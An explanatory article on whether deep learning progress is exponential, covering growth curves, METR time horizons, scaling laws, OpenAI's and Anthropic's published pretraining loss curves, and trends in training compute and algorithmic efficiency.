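# Is deep learning progress exponential, and can its rate be forecast?

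## What it means for deep learning to improve exponentially

Deep learning is the technique behind almost all current artificial intelligence, including chatbots, coding assistants and programs that recognise images. Deep learning systems have improved a great deal since about 2012, and many people call the improvement exponential. Others think the word is wrong, that nobody can know the rate in advance, or that the rate matters less than turning models into things people use. People disagree partly about the facts, and partly because they measure different quantities or plot the same quantity on different scales. Definitions and some arithmetic are enough to resolve the second kind of disagreement.

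A deep learning model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Developers train it on examples instead of writing rules for it. Whenever it gets an example wrong, an algorithm slightly changes the strengths of the connections between the units. After enough examples, the network can also handle cases that weren't among them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a modern system into stages. In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. A language model predicts the next piece of text at this stage, and the pretraining loss measures how badly it does this, so a lower loss is better. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model produces answers and the training process rewards the ones that people or automatic checks judge to be good. This is easiest in mathematics and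 programming, where software can test an answer. Developers and outside testers then compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a common scoring rule.

### Kinds of growth

Over equal periods, a quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount each time, while one that grows exponentially is multiplied by the same factor. If an exponentially growing quantity starts at x₀ and doubles every d units of time, it equals x₀ · 2^(t/d) after time t. Its graph is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same number. Exponential growth can be slow. For example, savings at 2% annual compound interest take 35 years to double.

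Growth is superexponential when the doubling time gets shorter, so the line on a logarithmic scale bends upwards instead of staying straight. A logistic curve starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Its formula is L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the time of the inflection point, where the curve is steepest and reaches L/2.

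Every column in the table below starts at 1, and all but the linear one begin by doubling about once per period.

| Periods elapsed | Linear, adding 1 | Exponential | Superexponential, each doubling 5% shorter than the last | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 49 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | about 11,700 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 16 | 32,768 | about 137 million | 7,662 | 970 |

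After five periods, slightly noisy data would not be enough to tell the exponential from either logistic curve, although one logistic curve levels off at 1,000 and the other at 10,000. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has this problem with its time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) at which an AI has a given chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives it as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve, because with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences lead to very different ceilings. The same ambiguity is also a reason against confident extrapolation, since a straight line on a logarithmic chart describes the past. In *AI eats the world*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) lists drawing straight lines on such charts among the things people do in bubbles.

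In the superexponential column, if the first doubling takes one period and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty periods. No physical quantity can double infinitely many times, so a trend of this form has to break at some point, and the formula can't be used to predict when.

### Doubling times

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year. The yearly factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of 7 months, 8 for 4 months, and about 10 for 3.6 months.

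These doubling times differ by only a few months, but they lead to very different time horizons. Suppose an AI has a time horizon of one hour today. In two years, its horizon would be about 11 hours (a long day's work) if it doubled every 7 months, 64 hours if it doubled every 4 months, and about 100 hours (two and a half working weeks) if it doubled every 3.6 months.

All of these are realistic rates for METR's measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced it, reports a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and adds that the trend may have sped up since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months, with a confidence interval from 107 to 161 days. Because the doubling time is in the exponent, that interval produces very different forecasts. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would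 grow to about 23 hours at the slow end and about 113 hours at the fast end. So even someone who is certain that growth will stay exponential can be off by a factor of about five after two years.

### The choice of scale

Whether progress looks exponential also depends on which metric is plotted. If an image classifier's error rate falls from 8% to 4% to 2% in successive years, its accuracy rises from 92% to 96% to 98%. A chart of accuracy seems to level off, because the yearly gain shrinks from four points to two, but a chart of the same results as error rates shows an exponential decline, with the error halving every year.

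In 2017, the blogger Sarah Constantin surveyed how much deep learning had improved performance in games, images, speech and language. On ImageNet, a contest in classifying photographs, she saw accuracy jump in 2012, when deep learning arrived, and then flatten as programs approached human accuracy. She concluded that progress in image recognition was slowing down. She later added a correction, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and so has to flatten however fast the errors disappear. She replotted the ImageNet results as the negative logarithm of the error rate, a scale on which an error rate that halves steadily appears as a straight line. The points from 2010 to 2016 rose roughly in a line, with the 2012 jump still visible. She also plotted six image recognition datasets this way and found clear upward trends in all but possibly one.

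The exception was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In her original figures, the best error rate on it roughly halved in the five years after 1998, from between 0.7% and 0.8% to 0.4%, then took about three times as long to nearly halve again. Progress slowed on either scale, so changing the axis does not restore the trend here as it did for ImageNet.

A falling error rate can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model can finish. Suppose a task is a series of steps, each step fails independently, and one failure ruins the task. A model that gets 8% of steps wrong then has an even chance of finishing a task of about 8 steps. At an error rate of 4% the length is about 17 steps, at 2% it is 34, and at 1% it is 69, so it roughly doubles each time the error halves. The same progress can therefore look like levelling off when measured by accuracy and like exponential growth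 when measured by task length. This calculation is a simplification, because real models can notice and repair their mistakes. It may still be roughly right for METR's measure, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

Equal steps on a logarithmic axis need not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling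 time could thus conceal a changing pace of progress.

None of these scales is uniquely correct, because the value of an improvement depends on the use. If someone corrects a classifier's mistakes by hand, cutting its error rate from 8% to 4% saves them twice as much work as cutting it from 4% to 2%. A driverless car maker may get no benefit from improvements until the error rate is down to a fraction of a percent. Capability in general has no natural unit, so "exponential" has a definite meaning only once the speaker has named a quantity and a scale.

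### Inputs, loss, scores and effects

People use the word "progress" for at least four things, and these can move at quite different rates.

The inputs to deep learning are chiefly computing power and money. *When will language models be good enough?* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the cost of training a model is rising roughly fivefold each year, and asks at what point the improvement stops justifying the expense. Exponential growth in spending is not in itself an improvement, and it would be bad news if the results grew only linearly.

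Pretraining loss falls slowly as inputs grow. According to the scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to computing power, data and model size, each further reduction of a given percentage requires multiplying computing power again. A developer can therefore increase computing power exponentially while the loss falls only slowly, just as the scaling laws predict. Users also learn very little from the loss, because it measures how well a model predicts the next word of text such as a web page, and hardly anyone wants a model for that.

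Most claims of exponential progress rest on task scores, which are closer to what people want but can also reflect inputs such as running time. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* points out that once a model is good enough for extra running time to improve its answers, longer time horizons might just mean that testers let the models run for longer. The argument does not establish that this happened, so one would have to check.

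Scores also cover some abilities much better than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes METR's November 2026 update. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

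Effects in use are the results of people relying on the models for actual work. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results often seem to overstate practical usefulness because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to automate jobs. Its test tasks are self-contained, mostly involve software, and can be scored by a program. The human times come from people who lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. The gap may be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate.

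The choice of quantity matters even among measures of effects. *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, which is very rapid growth for a product released in late 2022, but that at least 80% of users sent it fewer than 1,000 messages in all of 2025, or under three a day. Effects can grow faster than scores as well as more slowly. If a tool makes so many mistakes that somebody has to check all its work, a modest gain in reliability may make the checking unnecessary, and its use can then grow quickly.

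### The positions

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, argued in a September 2025 essay that results from several evaluations showed capabilities still growing exponentially, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. He compared talk of a slowdown to the early weeks of COVID-19, when commentators failed to take an obvious exponential trend seriously. Some expect growth to be faster than exponential because AI now helps with AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

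Others hold that progress is not exponential, or that it will soon level off. Some dispute the evidence, as *Large language models are not improving exponentially* does. Others accept METR's data but fit a logistic curve to them, whose inflection point was in June 2025. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* answers that someone who doesn't know what drives a trend should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

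A different view is that nobody can know the rate in advance. Evans argued in 2025 that people knew the physical limits of what could happen in the next year with PCs, the web and smartphones, but do not know how much better language models could get. Bengio and colleagues also call the pace hard to predict. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

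Finally, some people would rather discuss integration, the work of turning a capable model into a product or procedure that people use. Evans is in this group too. In his 2026 presentation, he tells companies to "presume radical uncertainty" about the technology. He spends much of the presentation on tools, workflows and company data, and on why so many people who have tried a chatbot don't use one daily.

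## Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 to 2026

The mathematics of pretraining loss is better developed than that of any other measure of progress in deep learning. Since 2020, researchers have had formulas that predict how far loss will fall as computing power grows. Outsiders could rarely check these formulas against the strongest models, because the companies kept their loss figures private. In late 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published loss curves going back more than three years. OpenAI's loss fell slowly until early 2026, then about seven times as fast.

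### Log-perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains log-perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester shows the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The average of this value over every token in a test text is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss.

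A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of 0. If the probability were always 50%, the log-perplexity would be 0.69, and if it were always 10%, 2.3. A log-perplexity of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean) of 40%, and 0.80 corresponds to 45%.

Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent, since a text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Lowering log-perplexity from 0.91 to 0.80 makes the stored text 12% shorter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, bases his case for log-perplexity as a measure on this equivalence. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a better compressor on a very large body of data.

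### Scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted scaling laws to language models. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found that similar ones hold for images, video and mathematical problems. For training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, the formula is

L = E + A / C^a

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E, A and a are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) describes one way to do it. The researchers train many models with different sizes, amounts of text and settings, keep only the lowest loss at each level of compute, and fit the curve through those best results.

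E is a floor on the loss L, because even a perfect reader can't fully predict a text. For example, nobody can deduce which of several equally good names a programmer will give a variable. Henighan and colleagues interpret E as an estimate of this randomness, and the remainder, L − E, as what the model still has to learn.

Each time compute grows by a given factor, L − E falls by the same percentage. With an exponent of a = 0.05, close to the 0.048 that Henighan and colleagues give for language, doubling compute lowers L − E by 3.4% and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%. Halving L − E takes about a million times as much compute.

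If compute doubles every d months, L − E halves every d/a months, which is twenty times as long when a = 0.05. If compute grows fivefold a year, for example, it doubles about every five months, but L − E halves only every eight or nine years. On a chart covering a few years, this decline looks like a straight line with a gentle downward slope. A sudden steepening does not follow from the law, so it needs an explanation.

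Working backwards from a fall in loss to the compute behind it is much less certain. Suppose, for illustration, that loss falls from 0.91 to 0.80 and a = 0.05. If E is 0.3, L − E falls from 0.61 to 0.50, which requires (0.61/0.50)^20, or about 50, times as much compute. If E is 0.5, L − E falls from 0.41 to 0.30, which requires about 500 times as much. The result depends even more on the exponent. The table repeats the calculation with roughly the exponents that Henighan and colleagues found for language, small images (32 by 32 pixels) and mathematical problems.

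| Exponent a | Extra compute if E = 0.3 | Extra compute if E = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (language) | 53 times | 517 times |
| 0.10 (small images) | 7 times | 23 times |
| 0.17 (mathematical problems) | 3 times | 6 times |

Henighan and colleagues could not meaningfully estimate the loss floor for language, even with data from the largest models of the time. Each of the two companies' test sets has its own floor and exponent, so nobody can calculate how fast compute grew from their loss curves alone.

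The formula also assumes that developers keep training models in the same way, but a better method can lower loss without more compute. Earlier scaling laws had suggested spending most of any extra compute on larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) suggested increasing model size and training text in about equal proportion instead. The researchers tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of the earlier Gopher, on about four times as much text. Both models took the same amount of compute, and Chinchilla had lower loss on every part of a large collection of test texts.

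According to *Fast and Simplex* (2025), studies have found that most new modelling and optimisation techniques shift the loss without changing the exponent. A typical improvement therefore lowers the loss curve once without making it steeper. If a company adopts several such improvements together, its loss drops abruptly, then resumes its usual slow decline from a lower level.

### OpenAI's curve

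Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November 2026. He wrote that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. He proposed that companies adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports data on 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested all of them on one fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The scores are for base models, meaning models after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

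Pachocki puts the pretraining loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, and reports that losses below 0.8 have now been reached, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, gives more exact losses for later models, along with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single number.

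| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out the unreleased model. Log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple is uncertain because the bend is recent and few models come after it. METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

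The forecast depends heavily on which of the two slopes is used. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, or about a year and a half at the old rate.

The first of the two lines also averages over uneven progress. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss dropped by about 0.08, which is more than three years' worth at 0.022 a year. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Only GPT-4.5, a larger model, stood out in between. The bend therefore comes after a long plateau. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by an average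 of 0.04 a year.

### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which contains Anthropic's own loss curve. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

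According to 机器之心, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus had a loss of 0.295 in February 2024. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026. In September 2026, Opus 5.5 reached 0.243 and Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, reached 0.237. Three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 have losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

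From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by an average of 0.02 a year. From Mythos Preview to the November model, it fell by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. Among released models alone, it fell from 0.250 in April to 0.237 in September, or about 0.031 a year, which is one and a half times the earlier rate. Combining released and unreleased models also exaggerates the speed, because a released model usually appears on such a chart some months after its pretraining ended, while an unreleased one may appear sooner.

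Techkoll reports that METR reached a similar conclusion in an update to its analysis, writing that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may come from the preceding years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The totals are consistent with this. Since March 2023, OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 20% (from GPT-4 to its unreleased model) and Anthropic's by 28%. These percentages are only a rough comparison, because the floors may differ, but they don't suggest that OpenAI has improved more overall.

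### Explanations of the break

Some proposed explanations concern the measurement, such as a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to o200k with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, which raises the average loss per token even if the model is just as good. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it should next to GPT-4, and the chart would understate progress during the plateau and exaggerate the bend. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't have caused the fall in 2026.

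The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. A small test set can distort the level of the curve more than its shape, because OpenAI scored every model on the same text, and unusually easy text would be easy for all of them.

An unrepresentative test set would be a more serious problem. OpenAI tested its models on code, and if it has increasingly emphasized code in training, they will have improved faster on that test than on text in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured the perplexity of 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and the paper's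 main result was nearly the same with each. This weakens the objection, but OpenAI may have shifted towards code more sharply than the makers of those 19 models did.

Changes in training procedure can also move the loss without changing what the finished model can do. Kaplan cites the learning rate, which sets how much each training example changes the model. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of training. According to 机器之心's account of his argument, reducing it differently can make the loss look worse without affecting final performance. Kaplan worried that companies might exploit this to stay under a limit. A change that lowered the loss, with no such aim, could have produced part of OpenAI's fall.

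Anthropic's curve is the best evidence that the speed-up is at least partly real. It comes from different data, so a quirk of OpenAI's test set would not affect it.

If the fall is real, the most ordinary explanation is delayed work. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model codenamed Spud followed around March 2026, almost exactly when the bend occurs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used computing power it already had for a few larger training runs in quick succession. gw estimates five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for this because outside estimates put the largest runs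 at three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

This explanation fits the plateau very well. It also fits the finding that most new methods lower the scaling curve without making it steeper, because a backlog of such methods would produce one large drop. It can't explain a faster fall at Anthropic, which had no comparable plateau, but the evidence for the faster fall is weaker.

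Larger runs are part of gw's account, but whether they could explain the fall without better methods depends on the unknown constants. A year at the new rate would take the loss from 0.90 to about 0.74. With an exponent of 0.05, that would require about 400 times more compute if E is 0.3 and about 20,000 times more if E is 0.5, far more than any company could add in a year. With the exponent of 0.17 that Henighan and colleagues found for mathematical problems, 6 to 18 times more would be enough. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would answer much of this question. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, larger runs explain the fall, and if they lie below it, OpenAI's methods have improved. Larger runs are probably not the main reason for the fall at Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most of the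 Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, and many took far fewer.

AI-assisted research would matter most for the future. If AI is already making AI research much faster, as Cotra has argued elsewhere, pretraining methods should be among the first things to improve. The timing fits, but we can't tell from a loss curve whether a person or a model had the ideas behind it. Pachocki seems to place the large effect in the future, writing that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says that AI itself would contribute to those discoveries.

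The three explanations lead to different forecasts. If the fall in loss came from a backlog of delayed work, it should slow to nearer the long-run average once the backlog runs out. If it came from larger training runs, it can continue for as long as the company can pay for them and find the hardware. If AI is speeding up the research, the fall could continue or steepen. OpenAI's unreleased model, at 0.732, is a further clear drop from GPT-6.2 Astra, but this is consistent with all three explanations. The backlog has the most specific evidence behind it, so extrapolating a fall of 0.156 a year for several years means relying on the less well-supported explanations.

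### Why the capability indices did not jump

If lower loss makes models more capable, a break in the loss should also appear in their test results. METR expected this because it thinks log-perplexity is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence. But neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index shows a break at the same time.

On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning written before answering. Log-perplexity depends only on the first ability, while the indices reflect both because they let models write as much as is useful. According to METR, the balance between the two abilities has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Scores could therefore rise through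 2024 and 2025 while the loss stayed flat, because the models were getting better at using their output.

For the total to stay smooth in 2026, though, gains from longer output would have had to slow at about the time gains from pretraining sped up. This could have happened because a company moved researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining, or it could have been a coincidence. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

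### The same loss, different abilities

The table of OpenAI's models confirms the first half of METR's explanation. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same log-perplexity, 0.904 and 0.902, but their capability scores are 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3, with a loss of 0.876, but scores only 137. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's models, where the three versions of Claude Sonnet with a loss of 0.279 scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

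Ivanov estimates that about half of the improvement in downloadable models (52%, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%) happened at constant loss. The study predicts the ECI scores of the 19 downloadable models from their log-perplexity and release date, which together account for 90% of the variation. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points per year of release date, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. Ivanov is not sure that the result holds for the leading companies' models.

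In principle, a model could be extremely capable and still have infinite loss. Ivanov's example is a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

A small reduction in loss can also matter more than it appears to. Henighan and colleagues trained models to predict images and then adapted them to classify photographs. The larger models kept getting better at classification even when their prediction loss had nearly reached its floor. The last small reductions in loss evidently came from learning information useful for recognising objects.

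None of this shows which abilities will appear at which loss. After OpenAI published its chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted where particular capabilities would fall on its vertical axis. This is a little unfair to outsiders, who had never seen the axis. But OpenAI's staff had the figures, and Pachocki's account of them also links losses to abilities after the fact: a model at about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". His forecast for 0.68 to 0.70, as overfeed.news relays it, is much more precise about the loss than about the abilities.

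## Growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency

A loss curve alone can't show how much of an improvement came from a larger training run and how much came from better methods, so researchers have tried to measure the two separately. Compute is easier to measure because outsiders can estimate the number of operations from a model's size and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and the training time. Even so, estimates of training compute's doubling time since 2012 range from 3.4 months to more than two years.

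### How fast compute has grown

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, looked at 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that the growth had stalled almost as soon as the 2018 analysis was published. GPT-3, which took more compute than any other model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that used the most in 2017.

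A jump in training compute in late 2015 probably accounts for much of the disagreement about its growth rate, as Sevilla, Heim and colleagues argued in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They collected 123 notable systems, the oldest from 1952. Starting with AlphaGo, large companies began to train a few models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as usual. A line fitted from the ordinary models of 2012 to the large models of 2017 is steeper because it includes that jump, while a line that starts with the large models excludes it. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted the two groups separately, compute doubled every 5.7 months for ordinary models and every 9.9 months for large ones.

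This division is debatable too. The researchers first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. The large group has only 16 models, so its doubling time could be anywhere from 7.7 to 17.1 months.

The latest figures are from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November. Training compute for frontier language models, meaning those among the five largest, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. Epoch AI finds that training compute for AI models of all kinds has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending.

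| Estimate | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | 15 systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Lyzhov | The same, plus 7 newer models | 2018–2020 | over 2 years | under 1.4 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 ordinary models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
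| Epoch AI | AI models of all kinds | since 2010 | 5.6 months | 4.4 times |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 times |

The estimates based on more models and longer periods agree fairly well, putting compute growth at four to five times a year. The two extreme estimates each come from a short period and a handful of systems, and extrapolating from them would have led to large errors. Over eight years, a doubling time of 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 300 million and one of 5.2 months by about 360,000, a difference of nearly 900 times even though both are exponential.

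The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. xAI had released that model in July 2025, and fivefold annual growth would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations a year later. A developer may have done a run that large without disclosing it. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which suggests that the strongest models no longer have to come from the largest runs.

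### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

A better method gets the same result with less compute. To measure the improvement, researchers choose a target result, such as a loss or error rate, and divide the compute the older method needs to reach it by the compute the newer one needs. This ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain. If the older method takes 10^22 operations and the newer one takes 10^21, the gain is 10.

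Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning famous in 2012. By 2019 it had fallen by a factor of 44, so efficiency had doubled about every 15 months. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that efficiency improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, doubling every 8 months. They fitted a statistical model to the published results of 230 language models instead of rerunning the old methods. Because newer methods and larger budgets tended to arrive together, their effects are hard to separate in this data. One critic, Whitfill, argues that correcting for this could shrink the estimate about tenfold.

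In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain through experiments. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the switch to the transformer itself, multiplied to 21.7, but all the improvements together gave a gain of only 7.9 because their effects partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for untested changes, such as better training data, the total stayed below 100.

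Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to about 10^22 operations, the compute used to train a notable model in 2023, gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage.

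Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. The compute-equivalent gain then grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If a is 0.08 and b is 0.10, for example, every tenfold increase in compute makes the new method's advantage 1.6 times larger, even without further innovation. If the exponents are equal, the advantage is the same at every scale. The exponents were roughly equal for the improvements since 2017 that the researchers tested together, which fits the earlier finding that most new techniques lower the loss curve without making it steeper.

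Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 3,360 by 2023, or 2.1 times a year. This is the product of a gain of 352 from the transformer, 3.7 from dividing compute better between model size and training text (the change that the Chinchilla experiment supported), and 2.6 from everything else. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, or adjustable connection strengths, and a small error in the exponents would change the 352 a lot. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have done better. The direction of the result seems more reliable than the numbers.

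If the paper is right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline used to measure it. In one of its examples, the efficiency of a series of increasingly large transformers of a recent type grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to standard transformers, the same series is always twice as efficient, so its growth rate is zero.

Much of the improvement in methods may happen only because compute is growing, which matters for forecasts that multiply the two trends. Fivefold annual growth in compute and 2.8-fold annual improvement in methods (the rate found by Ho and colleagues) would together give 14 times as much "effective" compute each year. If compute stopped growing, however, most of the improvement in methods might stop too, until someone found another change as large as the transformer.

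### What exponential inputs buy

People who argue against expecting exponential progress usually accept all this growth but question how much it improves models. The scaling laws already predict that loss will decline slowly, however fast compute grows.

In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) derive a similar result for error rates. Making a statistical model k times better takes at least k² times as many examples. Deep learning models have more parameters than examples, so the number of parameters must grow too. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it rises at least as k⁴. Across published image classifiers, it had risen faster, with about the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error rate took about 500 (2⁹) times as much compute.

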